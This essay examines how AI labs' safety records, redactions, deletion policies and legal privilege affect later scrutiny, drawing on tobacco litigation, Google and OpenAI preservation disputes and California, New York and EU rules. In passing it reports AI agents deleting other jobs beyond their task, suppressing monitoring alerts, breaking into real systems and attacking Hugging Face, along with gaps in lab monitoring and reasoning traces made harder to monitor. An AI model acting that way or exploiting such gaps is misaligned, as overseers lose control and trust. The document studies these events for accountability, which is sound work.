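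Corrections can easily end up in the wrong place. Anthropic's system card for its Claude 4 models gave wrong numbers for a coding test. Anthropic published the right ones in August 2025, in an addendum about a later model, and only afterwards corrected the original card. Until then, anyone who read only the original had the wrong figures. METR handled its two reviews of Anthropic's February report better, publishing both with an appendix that lists the differences.

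The table covers how to record a judgement but not which dangers a lab should assess. For models in internal use, the 2026 guide by Delaney and colleagues covers two threats: an AI system that misbehaves on its own, and an employee or contractor who misuses one. For each, the lab would report on means, motive and opportunity. For a misbehaving model, evidence of means includes tests of its ability to do AI research or to reason covertly. Evidence of motive includes logs of past misbehaviour and tests that tempt it to break rules. Opportunity covers what the model is permitted to do and who or what monitors it.

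American state laws leave companies wide discretion over what their reports contain, so the guide would make reports from different labs easier to compare. It also suggests that a report can usually focus on the most capable or riskiest internal model. That focus is sensible for a report but too narrow for a risk file, because the lab may be wrong about where the risk lies, as Anthropic was in February about its human feedback platforms.

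### An invented example: 4%, 10% and "low"

Suppose a lab is about to release a model that is good at hacking. The lab's public summary calls the risk of serious misuse "low". The final internal report gives a 4% chance that someone will use the model to cause at least $100 million of damage within a year. A draft written three weeks earlier gives 10%.

A reader learns from the summary only that the lab thought the risk was acceptable. "Low" could mean 4% or 10%, so even a disastrous attack would not show that the lab had been wrong.

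The final report is much more useful because it shows how the lab reached 4%. The lab multiplied a 20% chance of a serious attempt by a 20% chance that such an attempt would get past the safeguards. The second figure comes from a test in which 4 of 20 hired attackers got through. A reader can see that the summary roughly matched what the lab believed, but can't tell whether the belief was sound. Waiting for the outcome would hardly help, because a year without a successful attack is only about 7% more likely if the true risk was 4% than if it was 10%.

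The whole file shows the reason for the change. The draft used the same 20% chance of an attempt but a 50% chance that the safeguards would fail, because 10 of 20 attackers had got through in an earlier test. Engineers then improved a filter and repeated the test. The raw results show that the first attackers had 40 hours each and the second group had only eight, so the two tests are not directly comparable.

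| Test | Got through within 8 hours | Got through within 40 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fix | 5 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| After the fix | 4 of 20 | Not tested |

Over the same eight hours, successes fell only from five to four, which could easily be chance. If the fix did stop one attack in five, the 40-hour figure would be 40% and the overall risk 8%, twice the reported figure.

The chat messages show that a tester noticed this. Her manager replied that real attackers rarely spend a full working week on one target, and neither told the executives. The reader can conclude that the executives sincerely believed the 4% figure and never heard a worthwhile objection to it. The manager may have been right, and the reader could check this against the lab's records of how long real attackers persisted.

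If someone had leaked only the draft, the public would probably have concluded that the lab was hiding a 10% risk. The full file supports a less serious charge, so the lab itself would have a reason to want it preserved.

### What Anthropic publishes and what it cuts

Anthropic's August report is 186 pages long and covers events up to 15 July 2026. According to the blog rud.is, its accounts of particular failures are the most useful part, because they are specific enough to be proved wrong, and its risk ratings are the least interesting. For example, Anthropic disclosed that its automated monitors check all of some of the most common kinds of agent activity, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic in which a model used tools. The hacking incidents that led Anthropic to raise its misalignment rating all happened in this less-monitored traffic, according to the blog.

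Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company aims to give a brief reason for every redaction, though often in very general terms, so readers may be unable to interpret some redactions. The August report lists ten controls that protect Anthropic's models from theft. Anthropic redacted caveats on six of them without identifying which six, so a reader can't fully rely on any of the ten.

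Anthropic also withheld specific weaknesses in its monitoring, to keep them out of search engines and AI training data. An AI model could learn from a published description of those weaknesses how to evade the monitoring, a risk that tobacco companies did not face when they released documents about cigarettes. This is a good reason to redact while the monitoring system is in use, but it becomes weaker once the lab replaces that system.

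The public text fully redacts one incident. Anthropic gave an instance of Mythos 5 access to its internal Slack channels, documents and code, and asked whether the draft report misrepresented or left out anything the company knew. According to The Next Web, the model's review described the redacted incident as among the most informative about whether Anthropic's models are aligned, and said a more abstract account could have been published. It also called one section "more reassuring than the full record supports". Anthropic published these criticisms and called them fair. A review by the company's own product can't replace an independent one, but later readers can use it to decide which document to request first.

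Outside reviewers have seen more than the public. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) assessed the February report using five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tried to indicate where this material influenced its conclusions, so a later reader can see which conclusions depend on unpublished evidence but can't check those conclusions.

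Nobody has commissioned a comparable review of the August report. Anthropic's policy requires one only when a model can largely automate AI research and the redactions would prevent a reader from judging the risk. In other cases the Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for a review, but it had not done so by the time of publication. In a required review, the outside reviewers would see everything except what the law or the company's legal rights prevented it from sharing. They would then say whether any redaction mattered to their disagreements with the report.

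Members of Congress have asked for the kind of records a full file would contain. Rep. Casar's office complained that Anthropic had not fully answered questions about the 141,006 test runs it reviewed after its models broke into real systems. The office wanted to know which models and types of test the runs covered, what prompts the models received, what their written reasoning showed and whether anyone had warned the company beforehand.

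OpenAI's nearest equivalents to the Risk Reports are its internal Capabilities and Safeguards Reports, but the public mostly sees system cards. In August, The Next Web wrote that no rival had published anything comparable to Anthropic's account of its own safeguard failures. OpenAI has since released more, including its October report on agents that suppressed monitoring alerts. The published evidence that Simula compared for Google also consisted of system cards. Simula found that Anthropic gave more information than either company about whether test questions had leaked into training data, although Anthropic had stopped disclosing some details. Later readers could easily mistake this openness for carelessness, because the lab that published more would have more failures on record.

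### Chat messages and records written by AI agents

Formal reports tend to leave out arguments between colleagues, which at most companies now take place in chat. Chat messages are hard to understand out of context. "Fine by me" is useless without the message it answers, and a thumbs-up may be the only sign that an executive approved something. The file therefore needs whole threads, including reactions, edits and the list of people in the channel.

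AI agents can make it harder to tell who wrote a document, because an agent's analysis may carry the name of the employee who started it. Claude already writes a large majority of the code in Anthropic's main products and systems. For an agent's work, the file should also record the model version, the instructions it received and the person, if any, who checked the result.

It should also record when a person first read the document. In one experiment, Anthropic asked Claude to invent new kinds of training data that would make a model misbehave. Claude improved existing methods but declined to invent new ones, and staff found the refusals only three days later, when they read its notebook by hand. If an agent wrote a warning about a launch and nobody opened it until the following week, the company did not know of the danger at launch, in the sense defined earlier, though it might still have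 been negligent not to look.

Some of an agent's actions leave no usable record. In another case from the August report, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with access to very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs that weren't its own. Anthropic believes it meant to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this because it wasn't monitoring the employee's use of AI or the agents. Anthropic has since extended its monitoring to most other internal use of agents.

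Even a complete transcript may not explain why a model did something. Labs often rely on the reasoning a model writes before it acts, but if training rewards depend on that reasoning, the model can learn to write reasoning that looks good. Anthropic discovered that rewards had accidentally depended on the model's reasoning in about 5% of training episodes for Mythos Preview, and believes this made the reasoning harder to monitor. A reader who relied on those transcripts would need to know about the training error.

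### Assessors who work inside the lab

An embedded assessor is an independent evaluator with access like an employee's, usually working in the lab's own offices. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) argue that this access would let outsiders examine live systems, interview staff and follow up on surprises. Embedded assessors would also learn which records exist, whereas a reviewer who receives a finished report has to guess what to ask for.

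Labs have tried this twice. In February and March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's agent monitoring and found several new weaknesses. That summer, staff from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face. They couldn't question the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and they had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host embedded assessors, in Anthropic's case continuously.

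Charnock and colleagues want assessors to publish detailed reports at least every three months. The lab could redact sensitive details but not unwelcome findings, and the assessors would state whether any redaction affected their conclusions. The lab would then publish which recommendations it accepted. This would give later readers a second account, written at the time by people who had not made the decisions.

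One of the precautions they suggest, limiting what assessors can take off the premises to protect trade secrets, would make that account less useful. If the assessors' notes and copies stay on the lab's systems, a reader in 2040 will again depend on the lab to have kept them.

### How much to keep

A file broad enough to answer unforeseen questions would contain an enormous amount of text, which would be expensive to prepare for readers even though storage is cheap. UCSF's archivists estimated that well-prepared digital files cost 30 cents a page to archive. At that rate, archiving the 133 million exchanges on Anthropic's feedback platforms would cost about $40 million if each exchange filled one page.

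A lab could save most of that money by keeping everything connected to a decision and only a random sample of routine traffic. The decision records would include every test run the assessment relied on or rejected, every draft, and every message on the subject sent or received by the decision-makers. The sample would show what normal use looked like but could easily miss rare events. If 100 transcripts out of millions showed an agent doing something dangerous, a 0.2% sample would have about an 18% chance of including any of them. Labs should therefore keep a much larger share of the traffic from new models and sensitive systems.

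Privacy is a strong reason not to keep everything. Staff discuss illnesses and pay in the same chat channels as test results, and users tell chatbots private things. A lab could leave out channels unrelated to its models and replace users' names with codes. It should be more careful about removing the names of employees who wrote or approved assessments, since those names show who knew what.

Security is an even heavier burden, because a thief could use a complete file to learn how to defeat the lab's monitoring, and a terrorist could use it to learn which biological questions a model answers well. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) accept that showing auditors more technical material can improve assurance but also increases the risk of a leak. Their options include different levels of access for different readers,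 time limits, and "clean rooms", which are controlled environments for examining sensitive material.

These precautions restrict who can read a file, which is a better response to the danger than deleting it. They can end sooner for some documents than for others. A lab could publish a monitoring system's weaknesses soon after replacing it, but instructions that would help someone make a pathogen might have to stay secret indefinitely.

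## How records are lost: destruction, automatic deletion and legal privilege

Even if an AI lab documents its risks thoroughly, the records may be unavailable in 2040. Staff can deliberately destroy a document, software can delete it on a schedule, and lawyers can withhold it as privileged even though it still exists. Courts can address each of these, but their options depend on when the document disappeared and what the company intended, and intent is hard to prove.

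### Destruction: the McCabe case

Rolah McCabe, an Australian with lung cancer, sued the Australian arm of British American Tobacco (BAT) in 2001. The company could not produce many of the documents her lawyers wanted, because it had destroyed thousands of them under what it called a document retention policy. Companies normally use such policies to set how long they keep each kind of record, which saves storage and protects privacy. But the trial judge, Geoffrey Eames, found that from 1985 onwards the main purpose of this policy was "destroying damaging documents under the cover of an apparently innocent house-keeping arrangement", as the Center for Public Integrity reports.

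Much of the destruction took place in 1998, after earlier smokers' suits had ended and before McCabe sued. The lost material included a CD-ROM with images of 30,000 documents. According to Tobacco Control Laws' *McCabe v. British American Tobacco Australia Services Limited* (2002), Eames concluded that BAT and its solicitors, Clayton Utz, had deliberately denied McCabe a fair trial. In March 2002 he struck out the company's defence, so the jury only had to set the damages. It awarded McCabe $700,000.

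McCabe died that October. In December the Court of Appeal overturned the judgment, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *British American Tobacco Australia Services Ltd v. Cowell* (2002). The appeal judges agreed that BAT had not complied with discovery, but thought that striking out its defence went too far. The McCabe Centre's *The McCabe case* says they also preferred an "innocent" explanation of the policy. They ordered a retrial and told McCabe's family to repay the money, Chillingworth reports in *The fight goes on*. They held that a court could penalise a company for destroying documents before a lawsuit began only if the destruction amounted to contempt of court or an attempt to pervert the course of justice.

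Two courts therefore disagreed about the purpose of the same policy. A rule that discards everything after five years destroys embarrassing research along with routine paperwork, and nobody has to record which of the two prompted the rule. Clayton Utz maintained that its lawyers had only reviewed the policy and advised on its legal consequences, according to Image & Data Manager's *BAT wins appeal and right to re-trial*. After the reversal, the case is poor evidence that BAT set out to cheat smokers, though it illustrates how hard such intent is to prove.

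In 2006 the state of Victoria, where McCabe had sued, made it a crime to destroy documents likely to be needed in a future court case in order to keep them from being used there. Congress had created a similar federal offence, section 1519 of the US criminal code, in 2002, after the accounting firm Arthur Andersen shredded papers about its client Enron. Under that law, anyone who knowingly destroys or falsifies a record, intending to obstruct a federal investigation, faces up to twenty years in prison, even if the investigation hasn't started. Prosecutors must prove the intent beyond reasonable doubt, and a lab whose software deletes all messages after a year would normally have no such intent.

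### Automatic deletion: Google's chats

From 2008, Google's internal chat system deleted employees' messages after 24 hours unless someone turned the history setting on. According to the ABA Journal's *Federal judge who ruled against Google is 'taken aback' by its efforts to avoid paper trail*, the deletions continued after Google received a notice to preserve documents in the government's antitrust investigation. An employee who turned history on halfway through a conversation saved only the messages sent afterwards.

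A litigation hold begins when a company knows, or should know, that its records may matter to a future lawsuit. A complaint or a lawyer's letter is enough, and an accident that injures people usually would be too. The company must then switch off automatic deletion, work out which records could be relevant and tell the people who have them to keep them. The Department of Justice (2023) argued that Google's duty to preserve records began in mid-2019, more than a year before the government sued, and that for nearly four years Google had "systematically destroyed an entire category of written communications every 24 hours". The law firm Selendy Gay (2023) notes that many courts have found it unreasonable to leave automatic deletion on once a company expects a lawsuit. In one 2021 case, an Illinois court penalised both the company and its lawyers.

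Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs what a judge can do about lost electronic records. The judge first asks three questions:

1. Should the company have kept the information because it was in a lawsuit or expected one?
2. Did the company lose it by failing to take reasonable steps to keep it?
3. Is it impossible to restore the information or get it from somewhere else?

If the answer to all three is yes, and the loss has hurt the other side's case, the judge may order measures no greater than necessary to make up for it. For example, the judge might order the company to pay the other side's legal costs or bar it from using evidence drawn from the same data. The judge may impose severe penalties only if the judge also finds that the company intended to deprive the other side of the information. In that case, the judge may presume that the lost information was unfavourable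 to the company, tell the jury that it may or must presume so, or decide the case against the company.

Some federal courts, including those in New York, used to allow that presumption when a company had merely been careless. The rule's drafters ended this in 2015, partly because fear of the penalty was making companies keep enormous amounts of useless data. That concern was fair, but the change means a company can benefit from carelessness if the lost documents would have cost it more than paying the other side's legal fees.

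Three judges have criticised Google over the chats, with different results. In a suit by the games company Epic, Judge James Donato ruled in March 2023 that Google had not taken reasonable steps to preserve them. Google had told employees to turn history on for relevant conversations but left the choice to them, according to PYMNTS. Exterro's *E-discovery Case Law Alerts* reports that Google knew some were ignoring the instruction. Donato ordered Google to pay legal fees and postponed a decision on harsher penalties. According to Edelman's *Google Android Tying Confirmed Unlawful*, he later found the failure intentional and allowed the jury to assume that the missing chats would have hurt Google's case. The jury sided with Epic.

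Judge Amit Mehta ruled against Google in the government's internet search case in August 2024, but he did not penalize the company for failing to preserve records because the proposed penalties would not "move the needle" on whether it was liable. He warned that a company which leaves preservation to its employees "does so at its own risk". In a case about online advertising, Judge Leonie Brinkema wrote of Google's "systematic disregard of the evidentiary rules", but she also did not need to impose a penalty to rule against the company.

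All three judges tried to be fair to the parties before them. None of them could recover the chats, so historians can learn almost nothing from these rulings about what Google's staff told one another in 2021.

### The deleted ChatGPT conversations

The same rule is at issue in the news publishers' copyright case against OpenAI. In January 2024, a month after suing, *The New York Times* reminded OpenAI in writing to keep records of what ChatGPT produced for users. After the publishers complained about deletions in January 2025, the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, at first refused to order "wholesale preservation" (Wang, *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig*, 2025). On 13 May 2025 she ordered OpenAI to keep all the conversation data it would otherwise delete from then on. The district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld the order in June, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back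 Order To Preserve User Data in IP Suit* (2025). In October the two sides agreed to end the continuing duty, with some exceptions (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order*, 2025).

In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to penalise OpenAI. Their brief, News Plaintiffs (2026), accuses the company of destroying billions of ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted or chosen not to save, along with nearly all its records of how other companies' software used the models. It also accuses OpenAI of compressing tens of billions more conversations so that nobody could search them.

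The publishers say the deletions continued after Wang's order. The two sides had agreed on a sample of 20 million conversations for the publishers to study. OpenAI replaced more than a million of these because it had deleted the originals, and another 731,402 because of a processing error. The publishers also say OpenAI told the court in May 2025 that it could not search large sets of conversations, even though it already had a searchable collection of 78 million with users' identities removed.

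They want the judge to stop OpenAI from relying on the sample, treat it as established that ChatGPT's answers substantially copied their articles, and tell the jury about the deletions. To get the severe penalties under Rule 37(e), they would have to show that OpenAI probably meant to deprive them of the evidence. They also rely on another part of Rule 37, which covers disobeying a court order and does not require bad intent. A judge's specific order can therefore help the other side more than the general duty to preserve evidence does.

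An OpenAI spokesman called the publishers' allegations "blatantly false" and accused the publishers of trying to invade users' privacy (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight*). In its August reply, OpenAI said the publishers wanted to "rewrite history" and were seeking an "end run around proving their case" (MLex, 2026, *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’*). In 2025, OpenAI had told the court that it still held tens of billions of conversations, that the publishers had never tried to show these were unrepresentative, and that it had not deleted anything in response to the litigation.

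As of early December 2026, the court does not appear to have ruled on the motion. ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows AI copyright cases, lists no decision in its November coverage.

The largest number in the brief is for compressed conversations, and it supports the weakest accusation because OpenAI can decompress them, though doing so takes resources. The deletions users requested also have an innocent explanation, since people expect a deleted chat to be gone. The million replaced conversations are harder to excuse if, as the publishers say, OpenAI deleted them while a judge's order to keep them was in force.

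According to the brief, OpenAI keeps users' conversations in searchable form for 30 days before deleting or compressing them. Investigators would want these records after an attack, even though they are not risk assessments. They would have about a month to search easily for evidence that the attacker had consulted ChatGPT, unless OpenAI had flagged the conversation and stored it separately.

### Research routed through lawyers

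Legal privilege lets a company ask its lawyers in confidence whether a product is legal, a question it might otherwise not ask at all. Tobacco companies extended privilege to scientific research. Industry lawyers chose and funded "special projects" through the Council for Tobacco Research, a supposedly independent body, based partly on what would help the industry in court and in Congress. In 1979, a Brown & Williamson lawyer proposed sending BAT's scientific reports through the legal department so that the company could describe them as preparation for lawsuits.

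A judge can set privilege aside under the *crime-fraud exception* if the client used the lawyer's services to further a crime or fraud, even without the lawyer's knowledge. A client who tells a lawyer about a past fraud keeps the privilege unless the client is seeking help to continue the fraud. The other side must first give the judge good reason to suspect such misuse, usually without having seen the documents. The judge may then read them in private.

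In the Minnesota tobacco case, after years of litigation by the state, the court applied the exception to some of the papers the companies had withheld. Higher courts refused to step in, so the companies had to hand over about 39,000 documents in 1998, and a congressional committee put them online.

In Australia in May 2006, Judge Jim Curtis of a New South Wales tribunal for dust diseases found, on the evidence then before him, that BAT had adopted its retention policy for the purpose of a fraud, so legal advice about the policy was not privileged. His finding contradicted the "innocent" explanation that the appeal court had accepted in McCabe's case. The parties settled in July with no payment by either side, according to SourceWatch's *British American Tobacco's 'Document Retention Policy'*, so the finding was never tested at a full trial.

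Companies can also claim privilege without planning to commit fraud. Edelman describes a Google policy of labelling sensitive material "privileged and confidential" to try to keep it out of discovery. The label has no legal force by itself, but opponents must notice and challenge each doubtful claim.

When a lab's lawyers commission a safety assessment, privilege may protect it, depending mainly on why the lab wanted it. American courts disagree on whether legal advice must be a document's main purpose or only a significant one. A related rule protects material prepared because of an expected lawsuit, but generally not a report the company would have written anyway.

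Two lawsuits over stolen customer data show when legal privilege protects a company's investigation. After the bank Capital One was hacked in 2019, its law firm directed an investigation by the security company Mandiant. A court still ordered the bank to hand over Mandiant's report, because Capital One already had a contract with Mandiant for this kind of work and would have needed such a report even without a lawsuit. A few years earlier, the retailer Target had run two investigations, an ordinary one and another to help its lawyers, and a court let it withhold most of the second.

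By this reasoning, a lab would struggle to keep its standard pre-release assessment secret. OpenAI and Anthropic have publicly promised to assess their models, so they would have to write those assessments even if no lawyer asked. After an accident, a lab would have a much stronger case for keeping secret an investigation that its lawyers ordered for its defense. It could also run two investigations, as Target did, and the more candid one might never become public.

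The OpenAI copyright case suggests how little outsiders might learn about such work. OpenAI's list of withheld documents includes an item "prepared at the direction of" its outside lawyers, and the public version of the publishers' brief blacks out what the item is. The publishers also asked the court to make OpenAI produce, or at least list, certain evaluations made after the lawsuit began. The court refused but left them free to ask again. Without a list, even the publishers' lawyers may not know which evaluations exist.

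Judges do sometimes order lawyers to disclose their files. In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI's in-house lawyers to share their internal communications in the same litigation, according to Law360. The messages concerned the deletion of a set of pirated books that authors say OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. In December the authors asked Stein to leave the order in place.

Privilege also does not expire. A trade secret from 2026 will probably be worthless by 2040, but a privileged memo will still be privileged unless the company waives the privilege, as Purdue agreed to do for some of its documents.

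### A memo deleted on schedule

Suppose the lab employee writes the hypothetical one-in-ten memo in March 2026 and the lab launches the model in April. Attackers get around its safeguards in June 2027, and the victims' families sue that November. The law would treat the memo's loss very differently depending on how and when it happened.

| What happened to the memo | What a court could do |
|---|---|
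| The lab deletes messages after one year, so software removed the memo in March 2027 | Almost certainly nothing |
| The lab deletes messages after two years, so software removed it in March 2028 because nobody had switched deletion off | Order measures to make up for the damage to the families' case |
| An executive deleted it in July 2027 to keep it from the families | Presume it was unfavourable, or decide the case against the lab |
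| The lab kept it, but its lawyers claim privilege | Order the lab to hand it over, unless the author wrote it to get legal advice |

In the first case, the families don't meet the first requirement of Rule 37(e), because in March 2027 the lab was not in a lawsuit and had no particular reason to expect one. A litigation hold that begins in June 2027 can't recover what the software erased in March. Nobody has committed a crime either, because nobody meant to obstruct anything.

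The families could argue that the memo alone should have made the lab expect a lawsuit, since it put the chance of failure at one in ten. They would probably lose, because courts generally look for a particular foreseeable dispute, and almost any company that makes something dangerous can imagine being sued. If that were enough, a lab would have to keep nearly everything forever. The families could also argue that the lab chose a one-year schedule to get rid of such memos, but then they would need the kind of proof that failed on appeal in McCabe's case.

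A standing retention duty would cover the memo from the day it was written, whether or not anyone expected a lawsuit. If the law required labs to keep every document behind a release decision for ten years, the lab would have to exempt the memo from its one-year deletion schedule. The duty would need its own penalty, because breaking it would not automatically count as a failure to preserve evidence under Rule 37(e). The rule's drafters noted in 2015 that a company may have to keep records for other reasons without owing that duty to its opponent in a lawsuit. Ten years would be long enough for the families, but the lab could delete the memo in 2036, four years before the reader in 2040 looked for it.

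## What current AI laws make labs keep, and who may see it

California and the European Union already require AI labs to keep some safety records for a fixed time, whether or not anyone expects a lawsuit, and New York will do so from January 2027. None of these rules clearly covers the one-in-ten memo. The two state laws cover only what labs black out of their published documents, and require labs to keep it for only five years. The European rules require labs to keep more records, and for longer, but they don't say how long labs must keep records of who decided what.

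### California's five-year rule

*California Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025) covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of its duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. A lab that trained an equally dangerous model with less computing power would have none of these duties for that model, although a state department must recommend each year whether to change the definition of a covered model.

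The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

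Under SB 53, when a large company releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. If it does, it must describe each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years, which is the only retention period in the law.

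Anthropic redacted an appendix title in its February 2026 Risk Report. If the report counts as a document published to comply with SB 53, the company must keep that title until 2031. It does not have to keep the messages in which employees revised their survey answers, because those messages were never in the report.

A lab can avoid even this duty by omitting information instead of redacting it. In the earlier example, a lab's internal report gave a 4% chance of serious misuse, and its public summary called the risk "low". The lab would have had to keep the 4% figure for five years if it had included it in the summary and then redacted it, but the duty doesn't cover a figure that was never in the summary. SB 53 also gives no one a right to read the text a lab keeps. The attorney general could demand it only after opening an investigation, and a plaintiff could request it in discovery only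 after filing a suit.

SB 53 also requires large companies to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the company chooses. Only staff with a specific need to know may read these summaries, which are exempt from the public records law. The legislature reasoned that disclosure could "threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident". That is a good reason to withhold a description of a weakness that a lab has not yet fixed, but a much weaker reason to withhold a ten-year-old summary. The exemption has no end date, and the law doesn't specify how long the office must keep the summaries.

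Labs have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", but most categories of incident require death, injury or a catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents would not qualify under those categories. It could qualify under another if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get round its controls, in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk.

The memo's author could give it to the state attorney general. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage these risks if they tell the attorney general about a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. What they report to the attorney general is also exempt from the public records law.

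### The ban on misleading statements

SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This is the closest the law comes to requiring that a lab's public and private accounts match. To prove that "low" was misleading, an attorney general would need the internal report with the 4% estimate, but SB 53 doesn't require the lab to keep that report.

The ban doesn't apply to statements that a lab made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time. A careful lab therefore has a reason to keep its file for its own defense. A retention duty is most needed for labs whose files would show bad faith, because they have a reason not to keep them.

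Penalties go up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a large company's annual revenue. Only the attorney general can sue for them. The penalty clause covers failing to publish or send a required document, making a misleading statement, failing to report an incident, and breaking the company's own published safety framework. It doesn't expressly mention failing to keep redacted information.

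The state could try to punish that failure in other ways. If a lab's framework promised to keep certain records, the state could argue that deleting them broke the framework. It could also try California's consumer law, which covers unlawful business practices and which the attorney general is using against OpenAI. But a lab's lawyers could contest either argument, and the state would have needed neither if the penalty clause had included one more phrase.

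### How the duties narrowed

California's legislature had passed a much broader retention duty in August 2024. The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), known as SB 1047, would have required labs to record their tests and results in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. Labs would have had to keep those records, their full safety protocols and an outside auditor's annual reports for as long as the model was available, plus five years. The attorney general, but not the public, could have requested unredacted copies of the protocols and audit reports.

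SB 1047 would also have required labs to give employees an anonymous channel for safety concerns and to keep each concern and the company's response for at least seven years. This would have covered the memo and any response if the memo's author had used the channel. SB 53 requires a similar channel but doesn't set a period for keeping the concerns or responses.

The record-keeping duties in SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, were stronger than the penalties for breaking them. The large fines would have applied only if a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. They could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation, and 30% for later ones. For a missing record alone, the state would mainly have had to seek a court order. However, a judge deciding whether a lab had taken reasonable care could have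 considered how rigorously it documented its risks, so poor records might have weakened its defense.

New York's legislature passed a similar rule in June 2025. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2025) would have required labs to keep their safety protocols, with the date of every revision, and test records detailed enough to repeat the tests, for as long as the model was deployed plus five years. Violating this or any other duty in that part of the act could have cost a lab up to $10 million the first time and up to $30 million after that. State officials could have read the protocol with only the redactions that federal law required. They would have had no equivalent right to the test records, which would have been better evidence of whether the protocol worked. Legislators had already removed a requirement for outside audits, according to MultiState's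 *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes, and signed the amendments containing them on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that the changes followed pressure from the technology industry. New York's transparency reports now match California's exactly, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The common standard is the weaker of the two, though companies could fairly argue that one set of rules is easier to follow. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, requires labs to keep only redacted information, for five years. The amendments also lowered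 the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million and removed failure to keep records from the penalty clause.

New York's version has some advantages over California's. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will receive the summaries on internal use, and labs need its agreement to send them on any schedule other than every three months. The office can pass the summaries to other public bodies and must consider sending them to the attorney general. SB 53 expressly lets California's emergency office pass on incident reports and whistleblowers' reports, but not these summaries, so California's attorney general, the only person who can sue for penalties, may never see them.

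The New York office can also write rules, and may consider additional reporting and publication requirements. It could use this power to ask for fuller assessments instead of summaries. It is less clear whether it could make labs keep more records, because the amended act doesn't mention that.

The amended act also appears to contain a drafting error. Its exemption from New York's public records law covers reports on internal use made under section 1421, but the duty to send those reports is in section 1422. A journalist could argue that the reports are therefore public. A court would probably treat the wrong section number as a mistake, since the legislature plainly intended the reports to be confidential.

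### The European Union's code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to assess and reduce their systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks to the public. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out how to do this in a chapter on safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in another way that it complies with the Act. The European Commission's first list of signatories, published in August 2025, included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

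For at least ten years after placing a model on the market, signatories must keep detailed descriptions of its architecture, the systems it is built into, the evaluations they ran and the safeguards they adopted. A description of an evaluation has to include its results, so a reader in 2035 could learn that 4 of 20 hired attackers got past a safeguard. But a reader who has only the description, and not the transcripts, might not be able to check how the lab scored the attacks or find the tester's message about the shorter time limit.

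The code has labs keep incident records for at least five years from the date of the record or the incident, whichever is later. It covers serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks, so it would apply to an attack like the one on Hugging Face even if nobody was injured. Samwald and colleagues also explain that labs can't leave this work until after an accident because by then the relevant information "may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented".

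Signatories must also keep track of the "key decisions" in their risk assessments so that they can show them to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. The code sets no explicit period for keeping these records. Its ten-year rule comes straight after the list of technical descriptions and before the passage on decisions, so a lab's lawyers could argue that it covers only the descriptions. The AI Office could answer that every measure in the code is meant to be interpreted in light of its purpose, and that nobody can check a decision if the lab has erased the record of it. Signatories also needn't keep these records in one place until the office asks for them, which makes it easier to lose some without noticing.

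The AI Office receives other documents without having to ask for them. By the time a signatory puts a model on the market, it must normally give the office a Model Report that explains why the remaining risk is acceptable. The company may redact only what national security laws require. For its most capable models, it generally updates the report at least every six months and lists what it changed, when and why. This would let the office trace a correction like the one to Anthropic's miscounted survey.

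Signatories also estimate when they will have a model that reaches a higher level of risk than any of their current ones, and share the estimates with the office. These may be ranges of dates or probabilities. If the office keeps them, it could later check whether a lab's forecasts were accurate, including those of dangers that never materialised.

The public sees much less. Companies publish only summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken a safeguard if published.

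Article 78 of the AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential information that labs send to the AI Office. Officials must also delete data once they no longer need it for the purpose for which they obtained it. These rules protect companies from leaks, but they also mean a historian can't count on finding the regulator's copy.

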